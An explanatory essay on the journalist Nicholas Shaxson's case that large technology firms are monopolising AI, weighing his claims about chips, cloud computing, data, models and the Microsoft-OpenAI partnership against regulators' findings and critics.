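# Nicholas Shaxson on market power in AI, cloud computing and chips

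## Who Nicholas Shaxson is and what he means by monopoly

Nicholas Shaxson is a British journalist and author who writes about concentrated economic power. He became known for his books on tax havens and finance, and has campaigned against monopolies since 2021, when he co-founded the Balanced Economy Project. He and the group argue that a few very large technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, are extending their existing power into artificial intelligence (AI). They say these companies control things that AI developers cannot do without, and invest in firms that might otherwise have become rivals. Shaxson pushes hardest for forced breakups, in which a court or authority splits a company or makes it sell a business.

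Shaxson, born in Malawi in 1966, has reported on business and politics since 1993. In 2006 he began working for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens. His first book, *Poisoned Wells* (2007), was about oil and politics in West Africa. *Treasure Islands* (2011) criticised tax havens, and *The Finance Curse* (2018) argued that an oversized financial sector makes its country poorer. Some of that vocabulary recurs in his later work. *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024) likens the mark-ups that dominant firms charge to a private tax system.

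Three people were running the Balanced Economy Project in March 2021, while still setting it up: Shaxson, the tax campaigner John Christensen and the competition lawyer Michelle Meagher. The blog Tax Research UK named them that month in *The Counterbalance* (2021), which reprinted the second issue of the group's newsletter. The newsletter, also called The Counterbalance, became roughly monthly.

Shaxson left in 2024 to write a book on monopolies and market power. The book appears to have no public title or publication date yet, and his author's note at the American magazine *The Nation* still lists *The Finance Curse* as his latest. In 2025–26 he was a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. *Announcing the 2025-26 Carr-Ryan Center Fellows* lists him in the center's technology programme, whose theme is "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy". Surveillance capitalism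 is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that profit by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it.

### What he has written about AI, and what others wrote

Only a small part of the work Shaxson has put his name to is about AI. The more sweeping statements come from texts that his organisation published or supported, so it is important to distinguish who wrote each one.

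The longest signed work is the July 2024 report with Claire Godfrey, published by the Balanced Economy Project. It makes a general case for breakups and discusses AI in only a few passages. Shaxson and Godfrey write that large technology firms are "fast locking down" AI, warn that the result could be among the most dangerous forms of monopoly, and propose separating the ownership of data from its storage and its analysis. They give no market figures for AI. For the claim that these firms are monopolising the field, they cite a 2023 report by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group. An earlier newsletter article, the Balanced Economy Project's *Fourteen reasons to break up dominant firms*, which Shaxson wrote with the lawyer Laurel Kilgour, makes much of the same case. Shaxson and Kilgour don't discuss AI there, but they do ask why one company should own both Amazon's shop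 and its cloud business.

Two joint submissions to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, in 2024 concerned deals between large technology firms and AI developers. Article 19, a free-expression group, published the first as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). Foxglove's *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024) names six partner organisations in that submission, including the Balanced Economy Project. The Balanced Economy Project says in *Civil society submission to the UK’s CMA on dangerous AI partnerships* that it co-signed the second, but a footnote in Article 19's version (2024) records that it supported the submission without seeking the status of an interested party. The strongest claim, that AI is "rapidly tipping towards monopoly", comes from an unsigned web statement by the Balanced Economy Project,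 *Civil society calls on the UK’s CMA to investigate the Microsoft-OpenAI monopolisation gambit*. The statement expresses the group's view while Shaxson was there, but he has not published that finding under his own name.

Three signed pieces from 2025 and after bear on the subject:

- On 6 February 2025 Shaxson (2025), in *EU vs. US or People vs. Billionaires?*, argued that Americans and Europeans share an interest in curbing corporate power, beginning with a breakup of Google's advertising business.
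- In November 2025 came *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025), a paper he wrote with Aline Blankertz and Brianna Rock. Its thesis is that a count of takeovers misses most of Google's reach, because the company announced 5,899 investments in other firms over fifteen years.
- During the fellowship Shaxson and Rock published a short commentary on that paper. They urged the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, to block Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company whose software also works inside the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft.

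The Wiz commentary comes closest to AI infrastructure and warns that Google would gain access to the data of its rivals' corporate customers. None of the three is mainly about AI. Shaxson brings to AI a general theory of monopoly that he formed through work on advertising, retail, farming and finance.

### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack consists of the layers of supply behind an AI product: chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. A lawyer who asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract uses all five but sees only the application.

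The bottom layer consists of chips that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and has most of them manufactured in Taiwan. The second layer is cloud computing, which runs on these chips in data centres. A cloud provider such as Amazon rents out computing and storage from its own data centres, so a developer can buy processing power (which the industry calls "compute") by the hour instead of building a site.

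Data is the text, images, video and records from which a model learns. Google, for example, has a lot of it because it runs both a search engine and YouTube. How much this layer still matters is debatable. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, contend that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which a model learns by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. If they are right, a large store of old user data gives its owner less of an advantage than anti-monopoly campaigners suppose.

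Developers such as OpenAI use compute and data to train a foundation model, a large model on which many different products can run. The customer sees the application, which in the lawyer's case might come from Harvey, a company that sells legal software built on other firms' models. The law firm pays Harvey, Harvey pays the model's developer, and money passes further down the stack to a cloud provider and a chip designer. Some companies work at several levels. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, holds data, trains models and puts them into its own products.

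Shaxson and Godfrey list slightly different layers: data, cloud, "digital intelligence" and consumer services, with no layer for chips. They mention semiconductors in their report only as a geopolitical danger, because so much manufacturing is in Taiwan. Nvidia appears instead in the Balanced Economy Project's statement on AI partnerships, which lists it as a monopolist alongside Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple.

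The layers matter to Shaxson because of what he and Godfrey call cross-leveraging, where a firm uses dominance in one area to create dependence and profit in another. Their example is Google Classroom, a service for schools, which they say leaves pupils no choice but to sign up to Gmail. A German head teacher told them that the school had used Google for years and that moving its online teaching elsewhere would be a major expense. This is decent evidence of how lock-in feels to a customer, but it concerns school software. It applies to chips or foundation models only if AI developers face similar costs when they switch supplier, which would need to be shown.

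### Monopoly power without a single seller

A monopoly, in the dictionary sense, is a market with one seller. Hardly any company in the AI stack fits that definition. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out cloud computing, and several developers sell access to competing models.

Shaxson and Godfrey reject the test and define a monopoly as "a firm with significant and enduring market power", one that can act without needing to consider how competitors, customers, workers or even governments will respond. Economists ordinarily define market power as the ability to hold prices above the level that competition would allow, but Shaxson and Godfrey say the problem goes far beyond price. A dominant firm can also dictate terms to its suppliers or push environmental costs onto other people. The signs they look for include market share, high profits and mark-ups, barriers that keep newcomers out,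 lobbying power and cross-holdings between companies.

They present this as a definition that many regulators use, which is mostly true. The first half comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which calls a firm a monopolist if it has "significant and durable market power", meaning a long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. The second half comes from the European Court of Justice, whose *United Brands* judgment describes a dominant firm as able to behave "to an appreciable extent" independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Shaxson and Godfrey drop "to an appreciable extent" and add workers and governments to the list. The addition makes monopoly a political condition as well as an economic one, because a company that could ignore a government would count as a monopoly even if its prices were low.

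In the earlier article, Shaxson and Kilgour use "monopoly" even more broadly, as a blanket term for excessive and durable market power, including cases with more than one seller or more than one buyer. This suits an argument about AI, where the accusation is against several companies. But if Amazon, Microsoft and Google fight hard for the same cloud customers, each has to watch what the others do, so none of them fits the 2024 definition. To call all three monopolists, Shaxson needs to show either that the rivalry is weak or that each firm has customers who cannot leave.

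Shaxson's definition requires power to be "enduring", which gives critics their strongest argument. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre generally sceptical of tougher antitrust enforcement, argues in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* that several years of the generative AI boom have produced neither durable market power nor demonstrable harm to competition. The argument has force because such a young industry has had little time to show lasting power. It is weaker for cloud computing, where the leading providers were well established before the boom began.

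### The consumer welfare standard

The disagreement over definitions stems from a disagreement about what competition law is for. Under the consumer welfare standard, authorities judge a company's conduct or a merger mainly by its effect on prices, output and quality. They don't object to a firm's size if customers get more for less. The American legal scholar Robert Bork did the most to promote this standard, which came to dominate US enforcement from the 1980s.

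The name "consumer welfare standard" is slightly misleading, as Shaxson and Godfrey point out in a note. Bork's models added producers' profits to consumers' gains, which economists call a total welfare standard. Suppose a merger costs customers £10 million a year in higher prices but saves the merged company £15 million a year in costs. Bork's test would allow the merger because the savings exceed the harm to customers, while a test based only on the effect on customers would forbid it.

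Shaxson calls the standard a pro-monopoly doctrine mainly because it ignores harms that can accompany low prices, such as low wages, tax avoidance, forced labour in a supply chain and political influence, and because it presumes that big firms are efficient and pass the benefit on. He and Godfrey counter that presumption by citing Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, who holds that very large firms exhausted their economies of scale long ago. AI is an awkward case for Valletti's claim, since training a leading model costs more than most companies could raise.

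Shaxson says Europe held out for longer. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that US regulators had approved. The Bush administration then lobbied for a "more economic" approach, and new European merger guidelines followed in 2004. From 2005 to 2023 the Commission blocked 14 of 6,462 notified mergers, about 0.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in 1991–2004. These figures are consistent with Shaxson's account but don't prove it, because most notified mergers may well be harmless and companies drop some deals before a formal refusal. However, a broader rate that includes mergers the Commission discouraged also fell, from 1.6 to 0.7 percent.

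Shaxson and Rock recall that the Commission cleared Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick because it thought Google had neither the ability nor the incentive to monopolise advertising technology. They read the later court cases as showing that Google went on to do so. They blame the Commission's mistake on a style of economics that overwhelms regulators with complex models. But the Commission wrongly forecast how competition would develop, and a better forecast could have stopped the deal under the same standard.

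Amazon shows how the two approaches can judge the same firm differently. If a shopper buys a kettle there at a good price and receives it the next day, that counts heavily in Amazon's favour under the older consumer welfare standard. Shaxson and Godfrey look at the kettle's seller, who has to be on Amazon because the shoppers are. They say sellers typically pay half the sale value in fees, and they object that Amazon runs the marketplace while selling its own goods on it. They consider this monopoly power whatever the kettle costs. They also report lawsuits alleging that Amazon raises prices across the economy, including on other sites. If the allegation is correct, Amazon fails the consumer welfare standard too, so the two approaches are certain to disagree only where the low prices are real.

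AI may be such a case. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a little market power in the industry might be good, and observe that it is highly innovative despite having only a few players. Someone who judges by output and quality can accept that and wait for evidence of harm, but Shaxson counts the power to decide the direction of technology as a harm in itself, even when the products are good.

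## Chokepoints in chips, cloud computing, data and models

Shaxson and Godfrey trace this kind of corporate power to chokepoints, places in a supply chain that others must pass through and that one or a few firms control. They compare the food trade to an hourglass, with millions of farmers at the top, billions of consumers at the bottom, and a handful of commodity traders at the neck. The traders can profit from both groups because neither can easily reach the other without them.

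Their main digital example is Amazon's marketplace. Sellers have to be there because the shoppers are, and shoppers come for the sellers, so Amazon can fill search results with junk advertising without losing many shoppers. EU law calls some platforms in this position "gatekeepers".

They also describe a physical kind of chokepoint. Companies looking for the cheapest supplier can end up relying on one place, or even one factory, for a vital component. This gives power to whoever can cut off the supply, which may be a government rather than a company.

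The comparison with Amazon's marketplace only partly fits AI. A developer doesn't choose a cloud provider because the developer's customers are already there, and it can use two or three providers at once. If there are chokepoints in AI, they must come from something else, such as cost, scarce equipment or the difficulty of switching.

### The argument, step by step

Shaxson has never set out the argument about AI in full. Put together from his work and that of his allies, it has four steps:

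1. **AI developers need certain inputs.** Shaxson and Godfrey take this for granted. The list comes from von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report for the Open Markets Institute: computing power, data, capital, technical expertise and "ecosystems" of existing products.
2. **A few firms control those inputs.** Shaxson and Godfrey assert this on the strength of the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023).
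3. **Those firms can set terms, favour their own products or refuse access.** Shaxson and Godfrey argue this about dominant firms in general. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, in *AI and Market Concentration*, apply it to AI and warn that cloud providers could use their hold on computing power to favour their own services.
4. **So today's leaders stay in place.** Shaxson and Godfrey again have a general version, a "flywheel" in which more buyers bring more sellers, data and profit, which pays for takeovers. Von Thun and Hanley describe an AI version, in which a popular product collects more information from its users, improves, and attracts still more users.

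Nearly all the material specific to AI therefore comes from one organisation. Shaxson and Godfrey also thank Max von Thun for his help with their report, so the agreement between the two groups isn't independent confirmation. Von Thun and Hanley were more cautious in one respect, writing in 2024 that the technology giants "have yet to fully entrench their power" over AI. That is hard to reconcile with the Balanced Economy Project's description of a market rapidly tipping towards monopoly.

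### Chips

The argument is strongest for chips. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts Nvidia's share of the world market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI at about 88 percent. Nvidia also earns the kind of mark-up that Shaxson and his co-author treat as a sign of monopoly power. In its 2025 financial year, it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs.

Software makes Nvidia's customers reluctant to switch suppliers. Developers program its chips using CUDA, a system Nvidia designed for its own hardware. A team with years of CUDA code would have to convert, retune and retest it before switching. Von Thun and Hanley reported in 2024 that competitors had had only limited success with alternatives.

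But the 88 percent figure leaves out some of Nvidia's most serious competition, because it counts only GPUs. Google designs a different type of AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and trains its own Gemini models on it. Amazon has a line called Trainium. Von Thun and Hanley thought that chips like these were of little help to anyone but their designers. That judgement now looks wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both TPUs and Trainium, and in October 2025 announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs. A large developer can now build leading models without relying mainly on Nvidia.

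However, a developer that switches from Nvidia to custom chips may just be exchanging one supplier for another. Anthropic gets these chips through Google and Amazon, so switching makes a developer more dependent on a cloud provider. Custom chips are good evidence against a lasting Nvidia monopoly, but they don't reduce the cloud providers' power and may increase it.

The narrowest points in the chain are the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML. According to TRENDS Group, TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and only ASML builds the machines needed to print them. TSMC manufactures for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Shaxson's group does not accuse either TSMC or ASML of monopolising AI. His and Godfrey's warning about Taiwan applies to them much better than the argument about technology giants does.

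### Cloud computing

Amazon had about 29 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to the market research firm Synergy. Their combined share has barely changed in years, though Amazon's has fallen from about a third at the end of 2021. *The AI Supply Chain* (Iyer, 2023) cites an Open Markets estimate that the three companies together had over two-thirds in 2023, on a broader measure of the market.

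These figures cover cloud computing in general, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports a similar figure for AI from Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, who warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power. But developers can also rent AI chips from specialist companies outside the big three, such as CoreWeave, and a few developers, including Meta, build their own data centres.

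A market with three large sellers is an oligopoly, and oligopolists can compete hard. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argued in 2024 that large technology firms will inevitably play a key role in AI and that authorities should concentrate on making them compete fiercely with one another. Shaxson and Godfrey quote him in a note and point out that technology companies help fund the think tank. That funding is a reason to read Meyers carefully, but it doesn't refute his argument.

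Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google far behind. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year, which the CMA blamed on technical differences between the clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds, which put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage.

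Cloud providers can compete hard for new customers even when they have little reason to fear losing existing ones. For Shaxson this is the most useful official evidence, because it shows how a firm with large rivals can still have power over the customers it already has. The CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, but did not say the same of Google. The investigation ended without an order, though the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets, which let it set rules of conduct for particular firms.

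It is less clear how far this applies to AI developers. If a cloud provider charged 5 cents per gigabyte to move data out, a developer with a million gigabytes would pay $50,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Rewriting software for different chips costs far more, but the largest developers already do it. Anthropic buys computing from several providers, each of which would be very reluctant to lose its business. A hospital or an insurance company with twenty years of records in one cloud is in a much weaker position, and the British figures mostly cover customers of this sort.

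Some evidence suggests that cloud providers favour their own products. Cecilia Rikap (2022), in *How Cloud Services Allow Tech Titans to Act as Knowledge and Information Gatekeepers*, gives the example of Amazon copying Elastic's search software and offering it as a service on its own cloud. Elastic had published the code for anyone to use. Amazon took business from Elastic but did not destroy the company, which went on to reach sales of more than $1 billion a year. The Nation (2025), in a column about another Open Markets report, accuses the large providers of setting opaque prices, charging customers different amounts for the same service, and using their cloud power to shut out rivals in AI.

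Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, accept that the big cloud companies are a "choke point" in the economy, but find that they have moved from dominating partner firms towards collaborating with them. This makes commercial sense, because a cloud provider earns more when the developers that rent from it grow. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* treats the same fact as the problem. If every developer needs computing power, the companies that rent it out make money whichever developer wins. On that view, fierce competition between models does not threaten the cloud providers and may even benefit them.

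### Data and distribution

Much of the text used to train large models is on the open web, where any developer can collect it. Von Thun and Hanley argue that the largest firms still have two advantages. They can pay to clean and label the data and can bear the legal risk of using copyrighted material, and they hold private data nobody else can get, such as records of what people search for, watch and listen to. Von Thun and Hanley expect the private data to matter more as developers run out of public text.

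Exclusive access seems to be rarer than this suggests. Reddit licensed its discussions, which are valuable for training, to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later. Sites that sell data have good reason to license it to more than one buyer. The price still keeps out small developers, but companies that raise enough money, as OpenAI has, can pay it. The "feedback loop" has also worked for companies other than the incumbents. OpenAI constantly gets user conversations from ChatGPT, which it built without a search engine, a phone operating system or a social network.

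Distribution is the more serious worry. Asad Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, lists the places where Google can put its AI in front of people: its search engine, Maps, Drive, Chrome and Android. Microsoft has Office, Outlook and the programming site GitHub. Even if Microsoft doesn't refuse anyone access, an office worker who finds an assistant already inside Word may never compare it with a better one from another company.

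In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as its search engine. The court had earlier found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. The case was about search, and the court did not find that Google had a monopoly in AI. ChatGPT's success suggests that defaults can't keep out a product that people want. Defaults probably matter more once competing assistants are hard to tell apart.

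### Models

Owning the stack clearly helps Google, but Meta and Amazon show that it isn't enough to produce the leading models. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta isn't among them, although it has vast amounts of social media data, apps with billions of users, and the money to build data centres, on which it spent most of its roughly $70 billion of capital investment in 2025. It also gave away its Llama models for others to build on. Amazon has the largest cloud business, but it isn't among them either.

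OpenAI and Anthropic are independent in the sense that no technology giant owns them outright, although cloud companies hold stakes in both. Their success is some evidence against the claim that today's leaders stay in place. Neither was a large company when the boom began, and both now sell models that compete with those of their suppliers.

Model developers can become chokepoints themselves. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that the future of AI applications depends on who controls the infrastructure they need. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. This is one of the clearest cases of a firm in the AI stack refusing access to an input, and the firm was a young developer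 rather than one of the tech giants. The damage was limited because Windsurf could still offer its customers models from Google and OpenAI.

Chinese companies also limit what any model developer can charge. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines or on a cloud of their choice. The best of these are some months behind the leading American models, but they may be good enough for a company that wants to sort invoices or answer routine questions. DeepSeek came this close even though American export controls kept the best Nvidia chips from it, so even a chokepoint backed by a government slowed a determined competitor without stopping it.

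Open-weight models do less to weaken market power in cloud computing. Running them still takes computing power, which many businesses will rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Alibaba, itself a large cloud provider, has its own reasons for giving models away.

### Compute and better algorithms

Much of the argument assumes that success depends on enormous computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, complicates this assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

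An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. That is far more than most start-ups could pay, but dozens of companies and many governments could afford it. The largest models may have cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that a statement about "most" Claude models is consistent with the biggest ones having exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

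Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI systems did the work of ten times as many researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would speed up only about 3.5 times, because many ideas couldn't be tested until chips were free. The exponents behind this estimate are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

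Spending figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Part of that pays for serving customers rather than research. Even so, a single training run at the cost calculated above would be less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending.

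Better algorithms therefore weaken the entrenchment argument more for model developers than for their suppliers. They make it cheaper to build a model as good as last year's best, which helps newcomers and the Chinese open-weight developers. But they have not reduced what the leaders pay the companies that supply their chips and data centres.

### If the boom ends

A fall in spending might not help challengers either. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those that hit the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, many overbuilt railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems.

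The parallel is plausible because AI firms differ widely in their ability to survive a few bad years. A developer that has committed to buying computing for years ahead needs enough revenue or investment to pay for it. Google and Microsoft can cover AI losses with income from advertising and software. Von Thun and Hanley counted about $100 billion of cash at Google in 2024 and $75 billion at Microsoft, enough to buy a failing competitor at a low price.

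A crash would also hurt the companies that had built the most data centres, and it would make computing cheap for everyone else. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, new companies bought fibre-optic capacity for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. Google, then a young company, was one of the buyers. Wheeler's outcome becomes likely if authorities allow the largest firms to buy the failing ones. Merger law in the US, the EU and Britain can permit such purchases, because a company can argue that its target would otherwise have gone out of business.

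## Partnerships and investments: Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI developers

A large technology company that wants an AI developer's models can buy the developer, but competition authorities may review and block the purchase under merger control rules. It can instead form a partnership, providing money or computing power in return for a stake, a licence to the models or a promise to buy its cloud services. The Balanced Economy Project and its allies argue that companies choose partnerships to get most of the benefits of a takeover with much less scrutiny.

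The AI Now Institute points out that larger models need more computing power both to train and to run, and that this need pushed OpenAI and Anthropic into deals with cloud companies.

Shaxson has not written at length about these deals under his own name, but his organisation signed or supported three coalition submissions to regulators in 2024 that argue against them. His closest signed work is *Google's Hidden Empire*, which makes a similar argument about Google's many investments in smaller firms.

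### What the coalition told regulators

Seven groups wrote to the CMA, the British regulator, about Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 January 2024. In the text that Article 19 published, they cited Microsoft's reported $13 billion investment, its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider and its apparent right to license OpenAI's technology. They also cited Microsoft's role in bringing back OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in November 2023. They concluded that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" on important decisions.

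The coalition suggested several ways the deal could damage competition. Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models away from rival clouds, so that businesses wanting them had to use Microsoft's. As OpenAI's host, it might also see information about OpenAI's plans and customers that no other competitor could. The coalition also raised the idea of a "reverse killer acquisition", in which a company buys a rival and stops developing its own product because it can use the rival's. In an ordinary killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the rival's product. The coalition noted that Microsoft had ended support for its voice assistant, Cortana, in 2023, and asked which of its AI teams had shrunk since the partnership began.

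These were suspicions rather than findings. Much of the submission is a list of 22 questions about contracts that the groups had not seen.

By 30 January the coalition had grown to ten, and it sent a similar text to the European Commission. *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI "partnership" merger inquiry* (2024), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, adds that if Microsoft had "decisive influence" over OpenAI, the deal was a merger under EU law. If it didn't, the two were separate companies, and an exclusive contract between them might break the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. The Commission partly followed this reasoning. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but that her officials would ask more about the exclusivity clauses.

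The third submission, in May 2024, covered Microsoft's deals with the French developer Mistral and the American developer Inflection, and Amazon's with Anthropic. In Article 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), the coalition cites the CMA's count of at least 90 partnerships between generative AI firms and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. The count shows how common these deals had become, but not how many give the larger company influence, which depends on the terms of each deal.

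The coalition quoted emails from June 2019 as evidence of Microsoft's motive. The emails became public in the American case against Google's search monopoly. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The coalition reads the exchange as an admission that Microsoft was buying what it had failed to build. But Scott was most worried about Google, and an investment that helps a company catch up with Google can increase competition.

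### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. By then it had invested about $13 billion and was OpenAI's largest investor, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It invested more in October 2024.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it extensive commercial rights. OpenAI had to run all its research and products on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft got an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and each company received a share of what the other earned from it. But Microsoft had few votes and no board seat, and a non-profit organisation formally controlled OpenAI.

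On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft said it would hire any of them who wanted to join. On 21 November OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

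The coalition took this as proof of control. The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December and, after reading the companies' internal documents, concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff had organised the petition. The CMA accepted, however, that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. On these findings, "pulls the strings" overstated Microsoft's role, at least during that week.

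The evidence about ordinary business supports the coalition's case more strongly, although the CMA redacted many of the details. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA also found that Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computing power let it apply significant pressure. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices, and OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

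OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's investigation. It first said that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was listing five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage, with examples of how Microsoft had used that leverage. OpenAI was preparing a restructuring in which the size of Microsoft's stake was at issue, so it had an interest in complaining. But the change also shows that outsiders can learn little from what partners say while they are getting on well.

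### Why the British authority did not review the deal

British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing some of its plans. The next, de facto control, is the ability to decide that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling legal interest, such as a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches any of these levels, but it normally has only four months to do so after the deal is completed and the important facts are known.

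Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019. The CMA didn't investigate then because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft sent it a note about the $10 billion investment in February 2023, the CMA again took no action, reasoning that Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new agreements hadn't changed that. By the time OpenAI mattered commercially, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

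On 5 March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI, so there was no merger to review. It described Microsoft's influence as high, but found that OpenAI could still act against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors and other sources of computing.

Microsoft therefore gained from admitting its influence over OpenAI. It told the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, and the earlier that influence began, the less there was left to investigate. An investor can take an influential stake in a small company that no authority cares about, then invest ten times as much once the company is important. Under this rule, the extra money counts only if it gives the investor a higher level of control.

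The CMA's finding was about whether it had the power to review the deal. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and said explicitly that its decision did not mean there were no concerns. The decision therefore neither clears Microsoft nor supports the coalition's claims of harm, which the CMA did not test.

The terms also changed while the CMA was investigating. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 it loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and the CMA relied on this change in its decision. The investigation may have encouraged these concessions, and if so, it did some good without an order. But OpenAI also needed far more computing, which was reason enough to renegotiate.

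### The revised deals of 2025 and 2026

Teodora Groza, a competition scholar, argued on 21 March 2025, about two weeks after the CMA's decision, that the looser relationship had "all but erased" worries about OpenAI's independence. *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* (Groza, 2025) dates the change to June 2024. Groza's conclusion was premature, since the CMA had just described Microsoft's influence as high, but the contracts have since moved in the direction Groza described.

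In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27 percent of its for-profit company, a stake then valued at $135 billion. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts, but OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, emphasised how much Microsoft had secured.

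OpenAI's statement that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI" supports the theory of a reverse killer acquisition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people at most work. The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft's own research, so a large company that might have built a leading model had accepted limits on doing so. The coalition suspected something close to this in 2024.

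A year later, Microsoft's head of AI told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*). If the partnership held back Microsoft's own models, the delay seems to have ended once the contract changed.

The next revision removed most of the remaining exclusivity. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to it, which run until 2030, are now capped. Microsoft remains the main cloud partner, and new OpenAI products normally appear on Azure first.

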